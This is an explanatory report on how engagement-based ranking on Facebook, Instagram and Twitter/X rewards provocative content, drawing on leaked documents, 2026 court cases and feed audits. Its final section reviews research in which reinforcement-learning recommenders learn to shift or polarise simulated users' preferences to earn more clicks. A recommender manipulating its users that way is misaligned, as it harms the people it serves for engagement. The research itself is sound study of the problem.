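Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments were significant and between strangers, they alone would have been worth 144,000 points. BuzzFeed was struggling to get its articles about animals and self-care seen, and Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

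Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook employee found a similar pattern, reporting in an internal memo that November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. The employee then found the same problem across 13 other popular publishers and websites. This doesn't prove that negative comments caused the clicks, because people may also want to read the stories they want to argue about. Either way, a publisher watching its numbers would probably have learned that stories with more negative comments got more clicks.

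Political parties told Facebook that they had changed too. An April 2019 report by company researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but added that "you use what works".

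This is good evidence that parties believed the feed rewarded attacks, but weaker evidence of how much MSI changed politics, because parties would rather blame Facebook than admit that they had chosen to run negative campaigns. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

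### How anger went from five points to zero

Facebook added its reaction emojis in 2016, and from 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed that a post had made a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus add that Facebook often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Facebook said publicly only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

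At least one employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

An angry reaction was also ambiguous, because a user might be angry about the news in a post or angry with whoever posted it. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public comment that users could use the angry reaction to show they disliked something. Because the reaction earned a post points, doing so would have led the feed to show them more posts like it.

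Angry reactions were a small part of the total. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, that would make about 2.1 billion points a week for anger, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. The anger points mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news.

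Facebook reduced the value of every reaction to four likes in 2018. Staff proposed treating anger differently in 2019, but the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the "voice of caution" had won, and the company didn't try to distinguish between emotions. One employee gave a reasonable argument for treating all reactions alike, saying that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

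In 2020, further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts. Facebook first cut all reactions to 1.5 points, then cut anger to zero that September. Public relations seems to have played a part, since a planning document mentions asking the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

Data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, people used Facebook as much as before. If so, the company had rewarded angry reactions for three years without needing to do so to keep people active.

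Merrill and Oremus give no numbers for that result. At about the same time, Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from removing the points for anger.

### Scores too high to cut

Facebook could also lower a post's score if its systems classified the post as harmful. This cut, called a demotion, might halve the score, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average was in the hundreds, but a few posts scored as much as a billion.

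Halving a score of a billion would leave 500 million, so the post would stay at the top. Bringing it down to an ordinary score of 300 would take about 22 halvings. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", referring to demotions of political content.

High weights can cause such problems quickly. Facebook wanted people to broadcast live video, so at one time it multiplied the weight of live videos by as much as 600. According to an internal document, this was partly to blame for the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor-quality videos. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60.

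### Points for what other people might do

MSI also included "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that it would attract comments and shares as it spread from person to person through reshares.

In an example with invented scores, a friend's recipe gets 2 points for the user's own likely response and 1 for the expected response further down the chain of reshares. A misleading health claim gets only 1 point for the user's own likely response, but 8 for the expected response along a long chain of reshares. The health claim ranks higher, 9 to 3, even though the user is more interested in the recipe.

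Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for political and health content helped limit false information, and the company made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other topics. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

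This is probably the most damaging episode for the company. By then Facebook knew the formula was spreading harmful posts, but it still wouldn't accept a wider fix unless engagement was protected. Refusing to give up engagement to reduce provocation is different, though, from setting out to provoke people. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together and hadn't understood how the change might backfire.

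### Facebook's reply, and the limits of the documents

Facebook denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests before the launch. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which was why Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

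Stone's point is fair, though limited. MSI could reward outrage without being the main cause of political anger, and the documents contain no estimate of what politics would have been like without it.

The documents also have limits as evidence. Haugen chose which ones to disclose, and most people have seen only a portion of them through news articles. The technology site Gizmodo later published some in full after a group of experts reviewed and redacted them. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call the collection "unfiltered, if fragmented". They left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because those parts contained sensitive information.

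Many of the documents are notes in which one employee argued for a change, sometimes with colleagues disagreeing in the comments. They are most reliable on recorded facts such as the weights. The newspapers mostly agree on these, and a Facebook spokesperson confirmed in 2021 that anger was still worth zero. The documents are less reliable on effects on society, because internal researchers could see Facebook's data but usually couldn't compare it with what would have happened if the formula had never changed.

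### Where this leaves the photo of an ex

MSI gave points for things people did in front of others or sent to someone. A person who stared at a photo of an ex and then closed the app added nothing to the MSI count, though they produced some viewing time and perhaps a click.

In the earlier example with four invented posts, the photo of an ex with a new partner came first when the feed ranked posts by predicted clicks. If the feed instead gives 1 point for a like and 30 for a comment, and ignores closeness, the angry political post comes first with 3.68 points. The friend's holiday photo gets 1.80, the local news 0.65 and the photo of the ex 0.61. The photo of the ex comes last because the user hardly ever comments on it.

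MSI could still have raised an ex's posts in other ways. Congratulations under a relationship announcement, for example, may lead a model to predict more comments. Posts from an ex who is still a Facebook friend also avoid the reduction for strangers. But these effects would come from popularity and friendship, and would raise a cousin's wedding announcement in the same way. MSI was also only part of the ranking score, since Facebook used thousands of other signals.

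The Facebook documents support the general claim that when a company rewards an action, it ends up promoting posts that provoke it. They don't show that a feed learned to use images of exes this way. When people look at an ex's photo without commenting or reacting, the more relevant question is whether Meta was trying to increase the time people spent on its apps.

### What Meta's executives said in court

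That question came up repeatedly in lawsuits over harm to young users in 2026. In the first to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had left her addicted and damaged her mental health.

Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram's employees had no goals to increase the time people spent on it. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Kaley's lawyer showed him internal documents that seemed to contradict this. Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have time goals but had deliberately moved away from them to focus on how useful its apps were.

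One of the documents was an email in which Zuckerberg set a target of increasing time spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) dates the email to 2015 and says the target was for 2016. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2016 and says the increase was to take three years. His admission matters more than the exact date because it confirms that Meta once set such goals.

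In a recorded deposition that jurors watched in a separate New Mexico case, Zuckerberg said that time spent had been a major engagement goal and that other measures came in from 2017 (Lee, 2026). A 2016 email listed "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Lawyers in Los Angeles also produced documents about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the app's minimum age was 13 (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026).

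This timing fits the history of MSI. When Facebook introduced it, Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed and now heads Instagram, said the company had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent.

What happened after 2017 is less clear. Najib and colleagues report that Kaley's lawyer pressed Zuckerberg on documents from 2022 in which Mosseri described keeping people engaged, especially teenagers, as Instagram's primary goal. The Daily Journal reports that internal "milestones" showed average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these were targets. The difference matters because a company can forecast higher use without telling its engineers to make it happen.

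In August, a Meta executive told a jury in Tennessee that Instagram's algorithm wasn't tuned to maximise time spent, because its advertising would make less money if it were (MLex, 2026). This could be true even though Instagram lists viewing time among its ranking signals, because an algorithm can give weight to viewing time without being tuned to maximise the total.

The Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded Kaley $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The verdict concerned one person's childhood use of whole products, including features such as endless scrolling, so it is weak evidence about any particular ranking weight.

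Before the verdict, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said nobody disputed that Meta sought engagement. He said the plaintiffs had to show that Meta had intentionally addicted users and caused their injuries in ways the law recognises (Bansal, 2026, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*). Proving either point doesn't require evidence that a feed selected posts because they upset people.

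Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who is suing the company, made a claim closer to that in the same article. She said that after Mason Edens searched TikTok for inspirational quotes following a breakup, the app fed him pro-suicide videos until he took his own life. She also said TikTok "knew what would keep a sad kid hooked". His death shows why a feed's response to heartbreak can matter. But Stonelake worked at Meta, so her claim about what TikTok knew would need evidence from inside TikTok.

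A larger trial opened in Oakland in August, in which states accused Meta of misleading the public about harm to young people. Meta settled after just over a week, before the judge could rule on the evidence. It agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add safety measures for children, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026).

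## Do engagement-ranked feeds carry more provocative content than the alternatives?

Leaked memos and court exhibits are evidence of what companies wanted their feeds to do, but finding out whether those feeds carry more provocative content requires a comparison, usually with the posts the same person would have seen without engagement ranking. On Twitter in early 2023, posts in the ranked feed expressed clearly more anger than those in a chronological one. The evidence from other platforms is thinner and more mixed, partly because researchers have used different comparison feeds and measured different things.

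Someone who follows many angry columnists will have an angry feed however the posts are ordered, so an angry feed doesn't prove that ranking favours anger. Many earlier studies found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that these studies didn't account for whom people had chosen to follow. They designed an audit of Twitter to account for this.

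### The top ten tweets and the newest ten

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Over two weeks in February 2023, participants installed a browser extension that hid the page and collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Some took part several times, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines.

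Each pair comes from one person at one moment, so the two timelines can't differ because of who that person is or what was in the news. Mixing the tweets together also made it hard for participants to judge either timeline as a whole.

For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they themselves felt each emotion after reading it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile towards the other side and whether the tweet had changed how they felt about either side.

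Ranked tweets seemed to express more anger than those in chronological timelines, by 0.47 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much users' chronological timelines differed from one another in anger. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much (0.22 and 0.23), and happiness hardly changed. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.75. Hostility towards the other political side rose by 0.24 across all tweets.

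According to the appendix to a preprint of the study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), participants saw at least slight anger in 26% of the ranked tweets and 18% of the newest ones. For political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52%. Political tweets made up about the same share of both timelines, so the extra anger didn't come from ranking showing more of them.

Readers' own feelings changed less. Their anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09, but happiness also rose by 0.12. The researchers had correctly predicted the rise in happiness but had expected anger to fall, reasoning that companies test their feeds for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. The ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about the opposing political side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

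Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national election survey. They also answered questions about every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. But when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweet writers' emotions from the text alone, its ratings showed the same increase in anger. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate audit from the same winter, also found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in a chronological one.

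### Did people want the angrier tweets?

A defender of ranking could accept all this and reply that some people like angry tweets. Users can't follow an account only for its angry tweets, so ranking may pick out the ones they would have chosen themselves.

Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted 65% of the ranked tweets and 63% of the newest ones. This difference is surprisingly small, given that in Twitter's own experiments, ranking had made people spend more time on the site.

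For political tweets, people preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. They didn't want 22% of the ranked political tweets, compared with 16% of the chronological ones. So the defence that ranking gives people what they want barely holds for the feed as a whole and fails for politics, where ranking added the most anger.

The researchers then used the same answers to build a third timeline. They gave each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a variation, they broke ties against tweets that were hostile to the other political side. The appendix gives these averages:

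| Average for all tweets | Chronological | Engagement-ranked | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Share hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader wanted it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

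Ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences removed about three quarters of the anger that engagement ranking had added, and left readers happier than either the engagement-ranked or the chronological timeline did. The resulting timeline still contained slightly more anger than the chronological one, perhaps because about half of the tweets available for it came from the engagement-ranked timeline.

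Part of the improvement, the rise in the bottom row, was inevitable because the researchers picked tweets that people had already said they wanted. A platform would have to predict those answers before showing the tweets, and would often be wrong. It would also choose from thousands of posts instead of twenty, which could make the results better or worse.

The stated-preference timeline also had a political drawback. It was less hostile than the engagement-ranked one mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats but about as many aimed at Republicans. Readers' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

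The last column suggests that a platform could avoid this drawback. People wanted more than 60% of their tweets, so more than ten tweets often tied for the ten places. The researchers could leave out hostile tweets without giving people less of what they wanted or showing them more from their own side. However, the researchers hadn't committed in advance to analysing either timeline, and nobody scrolled through either one as a feed.

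### Switching ranking off, and switching it on

A chronological feed isn't always calmer than an engagement-ranked one. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users then saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although the Facebook users saw less uncivil language.

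One likely reason is that chronological order favours whoever posts most often. Reuters and the New York Times were the two most common accounts in Milli and colleagues' chronological timelines, appearing 1,061 times between them, compared with 149 times in the ranked timelines. An unreliable page that posts all day would have the same advantage. Facebook's ranking, by contrast, favoured posts from friends and lowered the scores of some posts that its systems classified as harmful, so switching it off may have removed some protection along with the incentive to provoke.

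The Meta experiment found no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments that switch ranking off could miss its influence. If a ranked feed has a lasting effect when someone first uses it, turning it off years later may not undo that effect.

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could test separately what happened when people left the ranked feed and when they joined it.

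People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more with X, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views. Neither switch had a significant effect on people's party loyalties or on how they felt about the opposing party.

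The researchers think this asymmetry comes partly from whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. By the end, a chronological feed would have shown people who had joined the ranked feed 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed off it. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there, so what they see may change less than expected. But people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently because they were different to begin with, for instance in wanting more control.

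The experiment's main results include no measure of anger or toxicity, but they do show how the content of the two feeds differed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Political posts were slightly more common in the ranked feed (50% against 47%), as were posts from political activists (27% against 22%). Entertainment accounts gained the most (52% against 42%), while the share from news organisations was much lower (11% against 27%). Showing more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations could well make a feed more heated.

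There are simpler reasons why changing what people see might not change what they think. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt straight after reading a tweet. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes between two weeks and three months into their experiment, when a passing irritation would have faded. Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, and the effects may cancel out. For example, less incivility might make a person calmer while more politics makes them less calm.

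An experiment that changes one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged, so people keep writing for an audience that mostly sees ranked posts. These experiments therefore can't capture the posting loop, in which people learn from likes what to write. If ranking has led people to write angrier posts over the years, the chronological feed will contain those posts too, and comparing the two feeds will understate ranking's effect.

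### Moving or hiding the hostile posts

A more direct test keeps the ranked feed and changes only the position of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X with a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, moving these posts changed how people felt about the opposing party, while switching the whole feed had not done so in their own experiment or in Meta's.

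These results are compatible because the extension targeted one kind of content, whereas switching feeds changes many kinds, each perhaps only slightly. In the Twitter audit, for instance, engagement ranking raised the share of hostile tweets by only about three percentage points.

Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If that is true more widely, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing likes or shares.

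Other evidence suggests that a company might lose engagement, and therefore advertising revenue, if it removed toxic posts, meaning anything rude, disrespectful or hostile. The extension that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave to users hid such posts altogether instead of moving them. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) covers an experiment with this kind of extension and concludes that toxic content increases engagement.

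Both findings could be right. Someone can read an ugly argument for ten minutes, scrolling past several advertisements, without liking or sharing any of it, so likes and shares would not capture most of what the argument contributes to engagement. Toxic posts also include much rudeness unrelated to political parties. Users can still reach a post that has moved down the feed, but not one that the extension has hidden.

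Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and a feed the team built, called "diversified extremity". The team's feed lowered the rank of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive discussion more likely. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

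The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Because it changed several things at once, it is hard to know which changes mattered. A few people produce a large share of posts on most platforms, so limiting their reach might have achieved much of the improvement even without detecting toxicity.

### Stated values and angry replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied what people want by asking about their values rather than about individual tweets. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model labelled the posts in the participants' feeds according to 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers then tested which values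 made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

The researchers compared the results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the opposite order). For all the posts from accounts a person followed, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the ranked feed promoted, it was −0.15, so ranking had a weak tendency to favour posts expressing values that mattered less to the user.

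The correlation also differed by party, at −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so X's feed may not have conflicted with Republicans' values at all.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). The posts they replied to matched much less well, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People sometimes reply to argue, and the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

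To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post they agree with and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For a post that annoys them, the chances are 0.5% and 1%. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, the agreeable post scores 0.127 and the annoying one 0.275. The annoying post ranks higher even though the user is about seven times as likely to react to the agreeable one.

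This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. The data on replies are also sparse. The study recorded 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65.

Stanford HAI, which helped fund the work, goes further than the paper in its article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), claiming that the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest" and that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper didn't measure outrage, and it found that people mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. The values X promoted most were rule-following, a secure society and tradition, while it demoted caring and dependability. A post praising tradition may annoy a liberal user without being provocative in itself.

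In the same article, Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, makes the more modest claim that platforms mistake angry engagement for a wish to see more of the same.

### Amplified compared with what?

Researchers often say that an algorithm "amplifies" a kind of post, meaning that it shows more of those posts than some other feed would. Whether a feed amplifies provocative posts depends on which feed it is compared with.

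Suppose the accounts a user follows have posted 100 times today, and 20 of the posts are angry. Only one of the newest ten is angry, because a newspaper has just published a batch of headlines. The ranked feed's top ten contains three angry posts, and the ten the user would choose contain four. Ranking has therefore tripled the number of angry posts in the top ten compared with a chronological feed, and raised their share by half compared with all available posts (from 20% to 30%), but it shows the user fewer than they would have chosen. A headline could accurately report any of these three comparisons.

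The chronological feed is a sensible comparison because many platforms offer one, but it isn't neutral. It favours frequent posters, and it depends on whom people follow, which ranking has influenced. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't account for this influence. If years of ranked feeds had led participants to follow angrier accounts, their chronological feeds would be angrier too, and the measured effect of ranking would be too small.

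Ranked feeds also change whose posts people see, as well as the order. In the Twitter audit, 57% of the ranked tweets came from accounts that participants followed, compared with 69% of the newest tweets, which included retweets of other people. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from adding strangers' tweets rather than moving the angriest friends' tweets to the top. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts, so their results don't cover posts from strangers.

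Popularity also complicates the comparison. Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. A chronological feed is full of such tweets, many of them dull. Almost any system that filtered them out would make a feed more emotional, even if it gave no particular weight to anger.

Finally, a company can make exceptions to its own ranking. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months before the audit, appeared 1,387 times in the 1,730 ranked timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones, according to Milli and colleagues' appendix. No other account gained nearly as much. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the two timelines came from a decision to boost Musk's tweets rather than from predicted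 engagement.

### Why anger is a poor guide to jealousy

None of these studies measured jealousy or singled out posts about exes. The Twitter audit covered anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, and the others measured things like toxicity, partisan hostility and values. Twitter is also an odd place to look for jealousy or posts about exes. Only 7% of participants in the audit said they used it mainly to keep in touch with other people, compared with 49% for entertainment and 36% for staying informed. The researchers also collected only public tweets, whereas many people share holiday photos and relationship news only with friends.

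Ranking may affect posts that provoke jealousy differently from posts that provoke anger. Angry people often reply, whereas people mostly just look at a photo of an ex. Twitter's formula in April 2023 did include a prediction of whether the user would stay on a tweet, but only for two minutes or more, which is probably longer than most people would look at a photo.

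## Can a recommender learn to change its users rather than predict them?

A ranking model trained only to predict the next click, like or reply may change users through feedback loops, but it can't learn to show someone a painful photo tonight to bring them back in the morning. A system can learn to do that only if its training rewards it for what users do later.

Reinforcement learning can give it that credit. In this method, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward in total. For a feed, an action is a recommendation and the reward is usually engagement. The system maximises a sum such as

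$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the engagement with this recommendation, $r_1$ the engagement at the next step, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts. At zero the system is "myopic" and cares only about the present step.

Suppose a platform counts likes and comments, which photos of an ex rarely attract. It can show one of two posts tonight, and each visit tomorrow will produce two likes or comments. The numbers are invented:

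| Post shown tonight | Engagement tonight | Visits tomorrow | Engagement tomorrow | Total if $\gamma = 0$ | Total if $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Ex with a new partner | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 8.2 |

The myopic system shows the holiday photo, while the long-horizon system shows the photo of the ex because the user will keep returning to check for news. The two posts tie when $\gamma$ is 0.5. To learn this, the system needs only records in which similar photos came before more visits, without having to represent jealousy or scheme like the men in *The Social Dilemma*.

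A long horizon can also protect the user. If the photo upsets them enough that they open the app only once tomorrow, its total falls to 2.8 and the long-horizon system learns to leave it out. A myopic system that counted clicks might show it anyway. So a photo of an ex at the top of a feed is poor evidence that the system is planning. It would be better evidence if the system picked a post that earns less now because of what the user will do later.

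### Incentives that training can hide

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users whose clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines the shift in its title as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. With a recommender, this can happen because individual users change their interests or because some kinds of user leave.

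"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive to change users as "present" if changing them would improve the system's score, "revealed" if the training process can detect it, and "pursued" if the system acts on it. Myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, is meant to keep this incentive hidden.

The test was a small game with the same structure as the choice between the two photos. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a whole point in the next round. With $\gamma$ at zero, it should always defect, and simple learners did.

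The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round started the next one a point ahead, so it was more likely to survive and be copied. Selection between learners therefore favoured choices that improved later rounds, even though each learner was still myopic.

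Companies do something loosely similar when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the most daily users. Krueger and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it suggests that a company could select a provocative feed even if every model inside it predicted only the next click, provided that provocation raises daily use.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article always raised their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so weak ones didn't respond to the incentive.

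Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that users shift in this simulation "by construction". They found that changing the training method increased the shift, even though the goal stayed the same. As a remedy, they tried rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small game but not in the news simulation.

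### Learning to polarise simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally define this worry in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. User tampering is "learnable" if a recommender can influence a user's hidden interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. The popular claim about recommenders is close to this second definition.

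In their simulation, a recommender shows one user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers added a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a 75% chance.

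A rough calculation shows how a recommender could get more clicks by changing a user's interests. If those interests never changed, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts (an invented number) are enough to push the user to the maximum. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the other 22 would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The recommender learned this strategy through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each choice. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence inferring the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. Then it switched to posts from the user's own side and got the clicks. It didn't use the strategy on the centrist user, since the rule gave it no way to change that user. It also used the strategy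 on simulated users that weren't in its training.

The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such an effect, not that real users have one. The strategy also brought little benefit, since Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy earned similar reward by choosing sources at random for ten posts and then sticking with whichever had done best. Yet training produced the polarising strategy every time they repeated it. A company that looked only at clicks would have found it hard to tell the two policies apart.

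### Measuring how far users have moved

A company might want to estimate how a recommender could change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this and tests it on simulated users.

The simulated users gradually shifted their preferences towards what they expected the feed to offer. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove nearly all users towards one of these easier-to-engage preferences. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

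Carroll and colleagues judged the result by scoring the items people chose against three sets of preferences: those people had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown randomly chosen items. The third set stands in for how people might change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
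|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but users got nothing out of it when judged by their original preferences. An engagement chart would show only the first of these results. The penalised version, which also earned reward for the other two scores, kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the myopic system's level. The researchers describe this drop as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

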